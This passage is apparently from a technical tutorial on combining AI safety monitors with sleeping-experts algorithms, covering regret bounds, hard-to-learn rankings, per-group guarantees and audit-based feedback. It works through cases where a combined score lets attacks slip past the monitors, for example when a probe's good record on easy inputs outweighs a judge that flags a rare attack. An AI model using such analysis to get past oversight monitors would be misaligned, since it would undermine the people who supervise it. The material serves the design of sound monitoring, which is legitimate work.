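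Running an ordinary algorithm on the sleepers' copied forecasts doesn't automatically solve this. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, explain which ordinary bounds carry over well. A bound based on the difference between the combiner's loss $\hat{\ell}$ and the expert's carries over well, because this difference is zero whenever the expert sleeps. A bound of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ stays valid but still depends on all 10,000 rounds, including the 9,500 when the classifier slept. A bound that shrinks when the expert's own loss is small doesn't help much either, because the combiner's losses count as the expert's while it sleeps.

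Gaillard and colleagues therefore give each expert its own learning rate $\eta_i$. The combiner multiplies the expert's weight by $1 + \eta_i(\hat{\ell} - \ell_i)$ after each round, and uses $\eta_i$ times the weight when it averages. With $\eta_i = 0.5$, an expert that loses 0.1 when the combiner loses 0.3 has its weight multiplied by 1.1, and a sleeping expert has its weight multiplied by 1. For learning rates of at most 1/2, the regret against expert $i$ is at most

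$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta_i} + \eta_i \sum_t (\hat{\ell}_t - \ell_{t,i})^2$$

when the starting weights are equal. A further version lowers each learning rate automatically as the squared differences accumulate, at the price of an additional factor that grows extremely slowly, like $\ln\ln T$.

### Algorithms that need no tuning

Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, remove the learning rate altogether. Their algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, keeps two numbers for each specialist: the regret so far, $R_i$, and the sum of the absolute differences between the combiner's loss and the specialist's, $C_i$. Both change only when the specialist is awake. The weight is

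$$w(R, C) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\max(R+1,\,0)^2}{3(C+1)}\right) - \exp\!\left(\frac{\max(R-1,\,0)^2}{3(C+1)}\right)\right]$$

If two monitors both have $C = 6$, but one has beaten the combiner by 2 in total and the other has matched it, the first gets a weight of 0.243 and the second gets 0.024. A monitor that has done worse than the combiner by 1 or more in total gets no weight, but it can regain weight later because the combiner keeps comparing its own loss with the monitor's whenever the monitor does not abstain.

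The regret against monitor $i$ is at most

$$\sqrt{3\,C_i\,\big(\ln N + \ln B + \ln(1 + \ln N)\big)}, \qquad B \le \tfrac{5}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2}\ln(1+T)$$

Since no single difference can exceed 1, $C_i$ is at most $T_i$, so this bound is again of order $\sqrt{T_i \ln N}$ apart from a slowly growing term. For four monitors and 10,000 rounds, it compares with exponential weights as follows:

| Algorithm | Regret bound, biology classifier (500 rounds) | Regret bound, general judge (10,000 rounds) |
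|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights tuned for the classifier | 19 | 196 |
| Exponential weights tuned for the judge | 44 | 83 |
| AdaNormalHedge, largest possible differences in loss | 87 | 389 |
| AdaNormalHedge, average difference of 0.05 | 19 | 87 |

The algorithm without tuning has much looser worst-case bounds than exponential weights tuned for the judge, even for the classifier. It has an advantage when the monitors and the combiner usually have similar losses, which is likely if most conversations are clearly harmless and every monitor passes them. It then nearly matches the best tuning for both monitors at once, and the builder doesn't have to predict how often each will abstain.

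AdaNormalHedge also doesn't need the number of monitors in advance. A monitor that a developer adds on day 90 counts as having slept until then, and starts with $R = C = 0$ and a weight of 0.198. Many ordinary algorithms need $N$ at the start, and Luo and Schapire point out that the conversion from sleeping experts to ordinary ones fails for them when $N$ is unknown. A new monitor's starting weight is close to the 0.243 of the established monitor in the example above, so a cautious developer might scale it down by a fixed factor.

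*Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2017) also avoids a learning rate. Its method starts with one unit of money for each specialist and bets repeatedly that the specialist will do better than the combiner. The fraction bet each time is the sum of the past differences in loss, divided by one more than the number of rounds in which the specialist did not abstain. The specialist's weight is the size of the bet, or zero if the bet is negative. The regret bound is about $\sqrt{2T_i(\ln N + \frac{1}{2}\ln T + 2)}$, which is 89 for the biology classifier.

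Regret can be much smaller than any of these bounds if the losses follow a stable pattern. Gaillard and colleagues show this for experts that never abstain, when losses are independent from round to round and one expert's expected loss is lower than every other's by at least $\alpha$. The expected regret against that expert then stays below a constant of order $(\ln N)/\alpha$, regardless of the number of rounds.

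### Graded confidence

A monitor can partially abstain by reporting a confidence $I_i$ between 0 and 1 along with its score, where 0 means abstaining completely. For the biology classifier, the confidence could be the estimated probability that the conversation concerns biology. Confidence is separate from the score. A score of 0.5 with full confidence means a firm estimate that harm is as likely as not, which is alarming if only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

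Gaillard and colleagues extend the copying method to this case. The combiner scales each monitor's weight by its confidence, and treats a monitor with confidence $I_i$ as if its loss were partly its own and partly the combiner's:

$$\tilde{\ell}_i = I_i\,\ell_i + (1 - I_i)\,\hat{\ell}$$

Suppose the biology classifier and the probe have equal weights, and the classifier gives 0.9 with confidence 1 while the probe gives 0.3 with confidence 0.5. The forecast is (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3)/1.5 = 0.7. It would have been 0.6 if the probe had been fully confident and 0.9 if it had abstained. If the conversation is harmful and the loss is the distance between score and outcome, the combiner's loss is 0.3 and the probe's is 0.7. The combiner then updates the probe's weight using a loss of 0.5, halfway between the two.

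The regret against a monitor now counts each round in proportion to the monitor's confidence:

$$R_i = \sum_t I_{t,i}\,(\hat{\ell}_t - \ell_{t,i})$$

Gaillard and colleagues obtain a bound of order $\sqrt{\ln N \sum_t I_{t,i}^2}$. If confidences are all 0 or 1, the sum is the number of awake rounds and the bound matches the earlier one. If a monitor reports a quarter of its former confidence on every round, the main term of the bound also falls to a quarter, whereas the best previous bound (Blum and Mansour, 2007) falls only to half. AdaNormalHedge handles graded confidence in much the same way, by multiplying each weight by the monitor's confidence, and its regret bound needs no change.

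### Replacing many experts with a few specialists

So far, each specialist has been a monitor built to cover one kind of problem. A builder can also create specialists to learn which rule works best in which situation. Freund and colleagues illustrate this with predicting the next bit in a sequence from the $k$ bits before it.

A prediction rule for this task is a table that gives the bit to predict after each possible pattern of $k$ bits. There are $2^k$ patterns and two choices for each, so there are $2^{2^k}$ tables. An algorithm that uses ordinary experts needs one expert per table to compete with the best table. An algorithm that uses specialists needs only one for each pair of a pattern and a prediction, which is $2^{k+1}$ in total. For example, the specialist for "after 011, predict 1" is awake only when the last three bits were 011, and it then always predicts 1.

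| Bits of history, $k$ | Patterns | Specialists, $2^{k+1}$ | Ordinary experts, $2^{2^k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | About 4.3 billion |

Only two specialists are awake on any round, so the combiner updates two weights instead of billions. Any table corresponds to a team of $2^k$ specialists, exactly one of which is awake at a time. With equal starting weights, the relative entropy between this team and all $2^{k+1}$ specialists is $\ln 2$. Freund and colleagues use an algorithm for absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts the expected number of mistakes if the combiner predicts 1 with a probability equal to its forecast. If the best table makes $L^*$ mistakes, the expected number is at most

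$$\frac{\eta L^* + 2^k \ln 2}{2\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}}$$

where $\eta$ is again a learning rate. For $k = 5$, this is $1.32L^* + 29$ with $\eta = 1$ and $1.05L^* + 117$ with $\eta = 0.2$. The smaller learning rate is better if even the best table makes many mistakes. Using 4.3 billion ordinary experts would give exactly the same bound, because the logarithm of $2^{2^k}$ is also $2^k \ln 2$.

In oversight, the pattern could be a set of yes-or-no facts about a conversation, such as whether it contains code or mentions an organism. The same approach can learn which monitor to trust on which topic. Suppose four general judges score every conversation, and each conversation belongs to one of ten topics. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, ways to assign a judge to each topic. Instead of treating each assignment as an expert, the builder can make ten copies of each judge, each awake on only one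 topic, and run SBayes on the 40 copies. By the bound for teams that take turns, the total log loss exceeds that of the best assignment by at most $10 \ln(40/10)$, or 13.9, which is the same bound as for running all the assignments as ordinary experts.

The copies also give a separate guarantee for each topic, so good results on common topics can't hide poor ones on a rare topic. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) applies such guarantees to subgroups of a population. Copies can also be awake only during a certain period, which helps when a monitor's reliability changes over time (see the later section).

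Topics can also be nested. A question about making a virus more transmissible falls under virology, which falls under biology. A narrow category can have a more accurate monitor, but it has fewer examples from which to learn whether to trust that monitor. Freund and colleagues arrange the tests that sort conversations into categories in a graph and attach a specialist to each edge, awake only when the conversation passes along that edge. The combiner's log loss can then be compared with that of any way of stopping early, such as using the general biology monitor for most questions but separate monitors within virology. If the graph has $m$ edges and the best way of stopping early has $k$ end points, with one edge leading into each, the combiner's extra log loss is at most $k\ln(m/k)$, or about 23 for 100 edges and ten end points. Luo and Schapire's version for bounded losses replaces $m$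 with the number of edges that conversations have used so far, so categories that no conversation has reached don't loosen the bound.

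## What the regret guarantees promise and what they leave out

The low per-specialist regret that SBayes and the related algorithms guarantee still leaves room for a combined signal that misses serious attacks.

### Three benchmarks

Per-specialist regret compares the combiner with one monitor at a time, on that monitor's own rounds. A stricter benchmark is the best fixed ranking, which follows the highest-ranked monitor that is awake. Many teams would write such a ranking by hand, for instance "use the biology classifier if it speaks, otherwise the cyber-misuse probe, otherwise the general judge". The strictest benchmark is the best fixed rule $\pi$ that picks a monitor for each possible set of awake monitors. If $E_t$ is the set awake in round $t$ and $\hat\ell_t$ is the combiner's loss, the regret against a rule is

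$$R(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\ell_t - \ell_{t,\pi(E_t)}\big)$$

Every ranking is also a rule, so a combiner that competes with the best rule also competes with the best ranking. In the four-monitor stream, the judge never abstains, so only eight awake sets are possible. There are 864 different rules for these sets but only 16 distinct rankings, since rankings that differ only in the order of the monitors below the judge behave the same way.

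Low regret against every specialist doesn't imply low regret against the best ranking. *One Arrow, Two Kills* (Gaillard, Saha and Dan, 2022) proves this with a small example that carries over to monitors. Suppose 5,000 conversations about biology come first, then 5,000 about computer security. A good biology monitor has a log loss of 0.1 on each conversation it scores, the general judge 0.2 and a poor security monitor 0.3. A combiner that always follows the specialist has no regret against either specialist. It also has no regret against the judge, because it loses 500 less than the judge on biology and 500 more on security. Yet following a ranking with the biology monitor first, the judge second and the security monitor third would have reduced the total loss by 500.

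SBayes can make this mistake. By the end of the biology conversations, the judge's weight has fallen below $10^{-217}$, while the security monitor, which abstained throughout, still has its starting weight of 1/3. The judge then needs 4,993 security conversations to catch up. Using a separate copy of the judge for each topic, as in the previous section, avoids the problem because the security copy loses no weight during the biology conversations.

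Kale, Lee and Pál (2015), in *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, tabulate which benchmarks an efficient algorithm can meet. "Efficient" means that the computing time per round grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of monitors. For ordinary monitors, the results are:

| Benchmark | Any sequence | Losses and awake sets drawn together at random | Losses independent of awake sets, at least one of them random |
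|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist on its own rounds | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Best ranking | Probably not efficient | Probably not efficient | Efficient |
| Best rule | Probably not efficient | Probably not efficient | Efficient |

"Probably" is there because the negative results assume that a well-studied learning problem has no efficient solution.

### Why the best ranking is hard to learn

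Computing time is the only obstacle to achieving low regret against the best ranking of monitors. A combiner could treat every ranking as an ordinary expert and run exponential weights on all of them, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{T n \ln n}$ for $n$ monitors. But it would have to maintain a weight for each ranking, and 20 monitors have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings.

Kanade and Steinke (2012), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, show that a clever shortcut is unlikely. Suppose someone wants to learn the best rule of the form "harmful if the conversation contains code or isn't in English", which is an OR of yes-or-no facts. The labels are noisy, so no such rule is perfect. Kanade and Steinke turn this into a ranking problem:

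1. For each fact, they create two specialists. One is awake when the fact is true and the other when it is false, and both always answer "harmful".
2. They add a default that is always awake and always answers "harmless".
3. Any ranking then flags a conversation exactly when at least one specialist ranked above the default is awake.

The example rule comes from ranking the specialists for "contains code" and "isn't in English" above the default and all the others below it. Every ranking matches an OR rule in this way, so an efficient algorithm for the best ranking would also find the best OR rule. The fastest method Kanade and Steinke knew for finding that rule takes time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ for $n$ facts.

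An efficient method would also solve the problem of PAC learning DNF formulas, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1984. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "(code and not English) or (organism and long)". PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning means using random labelled examples to find a rule that makes few errors. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that learning DNF formulas this way is hard under an assumption about pseudorandom generators. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which many other hardness results depend. The ranking result doesn't depend on that hypothesis, and the algorithm that refuted it still takes more than polynomial time.

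The reduction works because the set of awake specialists describes the input, so learning the best ranking can be as hard as learning a rule about the inputs. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) proves that the problem stays hard even if exactly one available expert has zero loss on every round. It also gives efficient algorithms for the weaker goal of keeping the loss within a constant multiple of the best ranking's.

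These results matter little to a builder with four monitors, who can run a separate copy of SBayes for each of the eight awake sets. Each copy's regret is at most the logarithm of the number of monitors in its set. These logarithms add up to $\ln 864$, so the total log loss is within 6.8 of the best rule's on any sequence. Kanade and Steinke point out that separate copies also work for larger collections if few monitors are awake at once. With 20 monitors and at most three awake, there are 1,350 sets, and the regret against the best rule is at most 1,384, or about 0.014 per conversation over 100,000 conversations.

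Guarantees for teams of monitors are harder to get. Suppose a builder can run only $k$ monitors on each conversation and wants low regret against every team of $k$, counted on the rounds when the whole team is available. This benchmark only replaces each specialist in the per-specialist benchmark with a team, but Kale and colleagues prove that achieving low regret against it is as hard as learning DNF formulas.

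### When rankings become learnable

Kanade and Steinke attribute the difficulty to the link between which experts are awake and how well they perform. Efficient algorithms are possible again if the losses come from a fixed distribution, whatever the awake sets are, or if the awake sets come from a fixed distribution that is independent of the losses, because either condition breaks that link.

Random server crashes fit the second case. If three copies of a general judge run on separate machines that crash at random, a combiner can efficiently learn which to prefer. Specialists that abstain by topic don't fit this case, because the topic determines both which monitors respond and how often they are wrong.

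Even with independence, the guarantee can be weak. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (Saha, Gaillard and Valko, 2020) studies bandit feedback, where the combiner sees only the loss of the monitor it followed. If each of $K$ monitors is available independently of the others, the regret against the best rule over $T$ conversations is at most of order $K^2\sqrt{T}$. If the availabilities can depend on each other, the paper's bound is of order $\sqrt{2^K T}$. With 20 monitors, this second bound exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about a million.

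Rankings also become learnable if monitors can retire but none can join or return. Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta (2019), in *Dying Experts*, show that at most $2^{K-1}$ rankings can then behave differently, or 524,288 for 20 monitors. Their algorithm groups rankings that currently follow the same monitor, so it needs only one weight per monitor. A simpler method restarts exponential weights after every retirement. If monitors retire on $m$ occasions, its regret is of order $\sqrt{mT\ln K}$, which is the best possible rate when the order of retirement is unknown.

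Another approach is to strengthen the per-specialist benchmark just enough to prevent the failure in the biology and security example. *One Arrow, Two Kills* does this with "internal" regret, which asks, for each pair of monitors, whether the combiner should have followed $j$ whenever it followed $i$ and $j$ was awake:

$$R(i \to j) = \sum_{t\,:\ \text{combiner follows } i,\ j \text{ awake}} (\ell_{t,i} - \ell_{t,j})$$

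In the example, $R(\text{security monitor} \to \text{judge})$ is 500, because the savings on biology no longer count. An efficient algorithm keeps every such regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ on any sequence. If the losses are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, this also guarantees low regret against the best ranking.

### Monitors that rarely speak

For losses between 0 and 1, the regret against a monitor that speaks on $T_i$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T_i \ln N}$. Dividing by $T_i$ gives the excess loss per round. With 20 monitors and constants ignored, the bounds are:

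| Rounds on which the monitor speaks | Excess per round, losses from 0 to 1 | Excess per round, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 0.024 | 0.0006 |
| 50,000 | 0.0077 | 0.00006 |

An excess of 0.24 is too large to be useful. Suppose a specialist is active on 50 conversations, five of which are attacks, and classifies all of them correctly. A combiner that passes all 50 makes five mistakes. The bound allows about 12, so the combiner could ignore the specialist without violating the guarantee. The second-order bound from the previous section is tighter because it counts only the rounds when the two losses differ, but it still allows $\sqrt{5\ln 20} + \ln 20$, or about seven, which is more than the five mistakes the combiner makes.

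The log loss column looks much better, but the total is still $\ln 20$, or 3.0. If that whole amount falls on one attack, the combiner can give that attack a probability of 0.05 even though the specialist gave it nearly 1.

More data solves the problem slowly. For losses between 0 and 1, reducing the excess to 0.01 takes about 30,000 rounds on which the monitor speaks. A biology classifier that speaks on 500 conversations a day would need 60 days, and reviewers would have to establish the outcome of every one of those conversations. These are worst-case bounds, and a real combiner may learn much faster. But for a specialist that rarely speaks, tests have to show this, because the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning.

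### When the combiner sees only one monitor's loss

The bounds in the table above assume that the combiner learns the loss of every awake monitor. If monitors are expensive to run, a builder might run only one on each conversation, so the combiner would see only that monitor's loss (bandit feedback). *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) gives an algorithm for this setting whose regret against every monitor is of order $\sqrt{TA\ln K}$, where $A is the largest number awake at once. With 20 monitors, at most four awake and 10,000 rounds, that is about 346, ignoring constants. The bound depends on all $T$ rounds, so it is the same whether a monitor is awake for 500 rounds or all 10,000.

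Nguyen and Mehta also prove that this weakness is hard to avoid. The best possible worst-case regret in this setting grows like $\sqrt{TA}$. Any algorithm that achieves this rate will, on some sequence, have regret against some monitor proportional to the number of rounds that monitor is awake, so the combiner's average excess loss on those rounds doesn't shrink as the sequence gets longer.

Here is a version of their argument with round numbers. A general judge is available for a million conversations, and 4,000 specialists are each available for a different block of 250. Following a specialist incurs 0.5 more loss than following the judge. Suppose the algorithm keeps its expected regret against the judge to 1,000, the square root of a million. It can then try specialists at most 2,000 times on average, or once for every two specialists. So some specialist has at least a 50% chance of never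 being tried.

Now suppose that this specialist is better than the judge by 0.5 points per conversation. Everything before its block looks the same, and the algorithm can't detect the difference until it tries the specialist. It therefore still has at least a 50% chance of following the judge for all 250 conversations, which would give it a regret of 125 against the specialist. Its expected regret is at least 62.5, or 0.25 points per conversation.

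The proof needs a number of specialists that grows with the number of rounds, roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. Nguyen and Mehta also note that it doesn't cover algorithms whose bounds grow quickly with the number of specialists. The result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a builder with 20 monitors, but it could apply to one who makes thousands of specialists by copying monitors for every topic and time period. Running all the awake monitors on every conversation avoids the problem if reviewers establish the outcomes, because regret of order $\sqrt{T_i}$ is then possible for each monitor.

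### A small total can hide a serious miss

Regret is a sum over rounds, so good forecasts on easy inputs can pay for a terrible one on a hard input. Suppose eleven harmful inputs arrive in a row. The general judge gives each of them 0.8. The cyber-misuse probe gives 0.99 to the first ten, which are easy, and 0.01 to the eleventh. SBayes starts both monitors with a weight of 1/2:

| | First ten inputs | Eleventh input | Total |
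|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's log loss | 2.231 | 0.223 | 2.455 |
| Combiner's log loss | 0.681 | 2.366 | 3.048 |
| Regret against the judge | −1.550 | 2.143 | 0.593 |

On each easy input, the probe's weight grows relative to the judge's by a factor of 0.99/0.8. After ten of them, the probe has about 89% of the weight, and the combiner's forecast for the eleventh input is

$$0.894 \times 0.01 + 0.106 \times 0.8 \approx 0.094$$

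A system that blocks anything above 0.5 would let this attack through, even though the judge alone would have blocked it. The theorem still holds, because the total regret against the judge is 0.59, below the limit of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

A longer run of easy inputs makes the problem worse. After 100 of them, the combiner gives each of the next five hard attacks a probability below 0.03, and the forecast recovers to 0.52 only on the sixth. A probe that is excellent on common attacks but misses a rare kind would cause this in ordinary use, without anyone trying to manipulate the weights.

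Low regret also doesn't mean the monitors are good. If the judge and the probe both give an attack a score of 0.01, SBayes gives it 0.01 too and has no regret.

A builder who can't accept such a miss can add a fixed rule alongside the learned score, such as escalating any conversation the general judge scores above 0.7. This rule would catch the eleventh input, but its false positives would add to those of the learned score, so the builder has to test the two together.

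### Weighting losses by cost

Another reply is to count serious inputs more heavily. Let $w_t$ be the weight of round $t$ and $W$ the largest weight allowed. If the conversation is harmful, the combiner multiplies each awake monitor's weight by $(x_i/\hat y)^{w_t/W}$ instead of $x_i/\hat y$, and it makes the matching change for a harmless outcome. Summing over the rounds on which monitor $j$ speaks, the guarantee becomes

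$$\sum_t w_t\,\big(L(\hat y_t, y_t) - L(x_{t,j}, y_t)\big) \;\le\; W \ln N$$

Suppose the first ten inputs in the example have a weight of 1 and the eleventh has a weight of 10. The easy inputs now move the weights much less, and the probe reaches only 55%. The forecast for the eleventh input rises from 0.09 to 0.36, a big improvement, but it is still below a blocking threshold of 0.5.

The drawback is that the limit is ten times as high, at 6.9 instead of 0.69. If no serious input ever arrives, the combiner can lose the full 6.9 on ordinary inputs. With $W = 1000$, ordinary inputs barely change the weights, so the combiner behaves almost like one with fixed weights until a serious input arrives.

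The method helps only when the inputs a monitor gets wrong have more weight than the inputs that earned it its good record. If all eleven inputs have a weight of 10, the forecast for the last one is again 0.09. A builder would therefore have to know beforehand that the rare kind of attack is more serious.

Weighting misses more heavily than false positives inflates the combined score. If harmful outcomes count 99 times as much as harmless ones, the score that minimizes expected loss on an input with a 1% chance of harm is 0.5. The combiner then favors monitors whose scores are too high, and its output can't be read as a probability. Weighting by topic doesn't have this effect, because the topic is known before the outcome.

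Losses between 0 and 1 can directly reflect how serious each mistake is. In the previous section's example, missing an attack had a loss of 1 and blocking a harmless conversation had a loss of 0.01. For four monitors and 10,000 conversations, exponential weights tuned for the judge had a regret bound of 83. If ten of that day's conversations are attacks, missing all of them adds only 10 to the total loss, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any attack is caught.

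The second-order bound is tighter because it depends on squared differences in loss, so disagreements that change the loss only slightly add little to it. If the combiner and the judge differ on every conversation, the squared differences add up to about 11. With the best learning rate, the bound is then 7.8, which still allows most of the day's attacks to get through. Over 100 days the bound grows to 78 while the number of attacks grows to 1,000, so the guarantee becomes meaningful only after months of reviewed outcomes.

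### A guarantee for each kind of input

A builder may care less about each monitor than about each kind of input, such as biology questions, conversations that contain code, or messages that aren't in English. These groups overlap, and different monitors may be best on different groups. The goal of multi-group learning is a single predictor whose average loss on every group is nearly as low as the best monitor's on that group.

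Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, reduce this problem to sleeping experts:

1. They create an expert for every pair of a monitor and a group. The expert is awake when the input belongs to the group, and it then gives the monitor's prediction.
2. They run a sleeping-experts algorithm through a set of labelled examples and save the weights at every step.
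3. For a new input, they pick one of the saved sets of weights at random, then pick an awake expert in proportion to those weights and use its prediction.

This extends the previous section's separate copies for each topic to overlapping groups. It also fixes the problem in the biology and security example, because low regret against the pair "judge, security" prevents lower loss on biology from offsetting higher loss on security. The last step turns a guarantee about past rounds into one about future inputs, provided those inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

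If $n_g$ labelled examples belong to group $g$, the expected loss on that group exceeds the best monitor's by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N G)}{n_g}}$$

for $N$ monitors and $G$ groups. With 20 monitors, 50 groups and constants ignored, this is 0.037 for a group with 5,000 examples and 0.37 for one with 50. Adding groups is cheap. Going from 50 groups to 5,000 raises the bound by only 29%, so the number of examples in the group matters far more.

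The published constants are much too large for direct use. At 95% confidence, Tosh and Hsu's theorem gives a bound below 1 only when a group has more than 75,000 examples. The formula is more useful for estimating how accuracy changes with group size than for guaranteeing a particular accuracy.

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an obvious alternative, splitting the inputs by their exact combination of groups and choosing the best monitor for each, performs poorly when there are many groups. With 20 groups there can be more than a million combinations, most with no examples.

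Tosh and Hsu also give a method that produces a readable list of rules for choosing a monitor. It starts with the best overall monitor. If some monitor beats the current list on some group by more than a set margin, the method adds "if the input is in this group, use this monitor" to the front, then searches again. If the first monitor has an error rate of 3% and every addition removes at least 0.1 percentage points of overall error, the search ends within 30 additions. The general bound for this method shrinks only with the cube root of the group size.

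A team can't write such a list from a table of each monitor's accuracy on each group, because the right order depends on what happens where the groups overlap. Tosh and Hsu construct two populations with the same group sizes and the same accuracies. Every list fails on at least one of them, where its loss on some group exceeds the best monitor's by at least 0.125.

#### When the error falls faster

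Tosh and Hsu showed that if every group has a monitor that makes no mistakes on it, the excess loss on a group shrinks like $1/n_g$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound for 5,000 examples from 0.037 to 0.0014. For the same case, they also proposed a simpler predictor, which picks a monitor with no errors for each group and takes a majority vote among the groups that contain the input. Their proof counts only $NG$ possible voting rules, or 1,000 for 20 monitors and 50 groups, but choosing one monitor for each group actually allows $20^{50}$. With that count, the bound for the vote grows in proportion to the number of groups.

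Sun and colleagues get the faster rate from the sleeping-experts method itself, and without perfect monitors. They use an algorithm with a second-order bound. Let $D$ be the predictor's loss on an input minus that of the group's best monitor. The faster rate holds for group $g$ if, for some constant $\gamma$ and every possible set of weights,

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid g] \;\le\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid g]$$

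Under this condition, the random variation in $D$ shrinks as the predictor approaches the best monitor, which makes small differences easier to detect. The builder doesn't need to know which groups satisfy the condition. The same predictor gets the faster rate on those groups and keeps the slower rate on the rest.

The condition holds, for example, if some monitor gives the more likely label on every input in the group and reviewers would not be close to evenly split on any of them. If reviewers would agree with the more likely label at least 90% of the time, $\gamma$ is 1.25. Borderline requests that divide reviewers evenly violate this version of the condition.

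The condition also holds, with $\gamma = 1/\delta$, if the best monitor's expected loss is lower than every other monitor's by at least $\delta$ within each exact combination of groups. A lead across a whole group isn't enough. For example, a biology classifier might be the best monitor for biology overall but no better than the judge on biology conversations that contain code. Sun and colleagues construct cases where the best monitor leads only across whole groups and no learning method can do better than the slower rate.

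#### What the builder has to supply

The builder has to name the groups, and the predictor must be able to tell which groups an input belongs to when it arrives. "Conversations that contain code" is a group of this kind. "Attacks" can't be one, because whether a conversation is an attack is what the system is trying to determine. The guarantee therefore covers the average loss on biology conversations but doesn't separately limit the share of biology attacks that the system misses. If 1% of biology conversations are attacks and every mistake has a loss of 1, a predictor that misses all of them has an average loss of 0.01 from those misses, which is below the bound of 0.037 for a group with 5,000 examples. To limit misses within a group, the builder needs labelled attacks from that group and a threshold calibrated on them.

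## Weighting monitors when few outcomes are checked and reliability changes

SBayes and the other learning rules change a monitor's weight only after someone determines whether a conversation was harmful. A team that handles 10,000 conversations a day might have time to review 100, and would naturally choose ones the system flagged. If the weights are learned only from those reviews, they can stay wrong indefinitely.

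### Why reviewing only flagged conversations fails

In the previous section's example, the general judge gave an attack 0.8, but it got through with a combined score of 0.09 because most of the weight was on a cyber-misuse probe that missed it. If a reviewer reads that conversation, SBayes cuts the probe's weight from 89% to about 10%, and the next attack of the same kind scores 0.72. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, nobody reads this one, so the weights don't change and every later attack of that kind also scores 0.09.

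The same bias affects estimates of error rates. In the first section's example, the probe flagged 30 of the 40 attacks it scored. Reviewers who read only the conversations it flagged would see 30 attacks, all of them caught, and would estimate a miss rate of 0% instead of 25%.

Researchers call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to Helmbold and colleagues, who in 1992 imagined a packaging plant worker judging apples by their appearance and finding out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In the protocol of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1, which corresponds to raising a flag when monitoring an assistant. Otherwise, it records a star in place of the label.

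Helmbold and colleagues' remedy was to taste some of the apples that look bad. According to *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), after $t$ tastings and $m$ mistakes, the learner tastes the next such apple with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$. With three mistakes, that probability is 10% after 400 tastings and 2% after 10,000. A falling rate saves effort if the apples stay the same, but attackers may try something new months later, so a constant rate is safer for an oversight team.

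### Random audits

Suppose reviewers audit each conversation with probability $q$, whatever the monitors say about it. The combiner then replaces monitor $i$'s loss with

$$\tilde\ell_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \ell_{t,i}/q & \text{if reviewers audit conversation } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average of $\tilde\ell_{t,i}$ is $q \times \ell_{t,i}/q = \ell_{t,i}$, so the estimate is unbiased. With $q = 1\%$, each audited conversation counts as 100 conversations.

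The price is more noise. For losses between 0 and 1, exponential weights adds at most $\eta/8$ to the regret on each round, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the losses can be $1/q$ times as large, an audited round can add $\eta/(8q^2)$. Only a share $q$ of rounds are audited, so the average is $\eta/(8q)$, and the expected regret against a monitor that speaks on $T_i$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T_i}{8q}$$

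With the best learning rate, the bound is $\sqrt{T_i \ln N/(2q)}$, which is $1/\sqrt{q}$ times the bound with full feedback. Auditing 1% of conversations makes the bound ten times as large. For four monitors, it rises from 83 to about 830 for a judge active on 10,000 conversations, and from 19 to 186 for a biology classifier active on 500. The classifier's bound is too loose to be useful, because it allows an excess loss of 0.37 per conversation.

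Dividing by $T_i$ gives an average excess of $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$, where $n = qT_i$ is the expected number of audited conversations on which the monitor speaks. The excess therefore depends on the number of audits rather than the size of the stream. With four monitors, 100 audits give an excess of 0.083, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 6,900 audits.

For log loss, the combiner can run SBayes on the audited conversations. Its regret on those is at most $\ln N$, so its expected regret on the whole stream is at most $(\ln N)/q$. An audit rate of $q = 1\%$ multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 10, raising it from 1.39 to 139 for four monitors. Over 10,000 conversations, that is only 0.014 per conversation.

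*Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (Neu and Valko, 2014) proves a similar result for options that are randomly available, where the learner sees an option's loss only when it is available. If each option is available with probability at least $\beta$, the bound grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. If the probability is unknown, the learner can keep using the last loss it saw until it sees a new one, which is also unbiased. This could help a team whose reviewers finish only some of their audits, as long as the unfinished ones are random. If reviewers tend to skip long or difficult conversations, the bias returns.

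#### Spending the audits well

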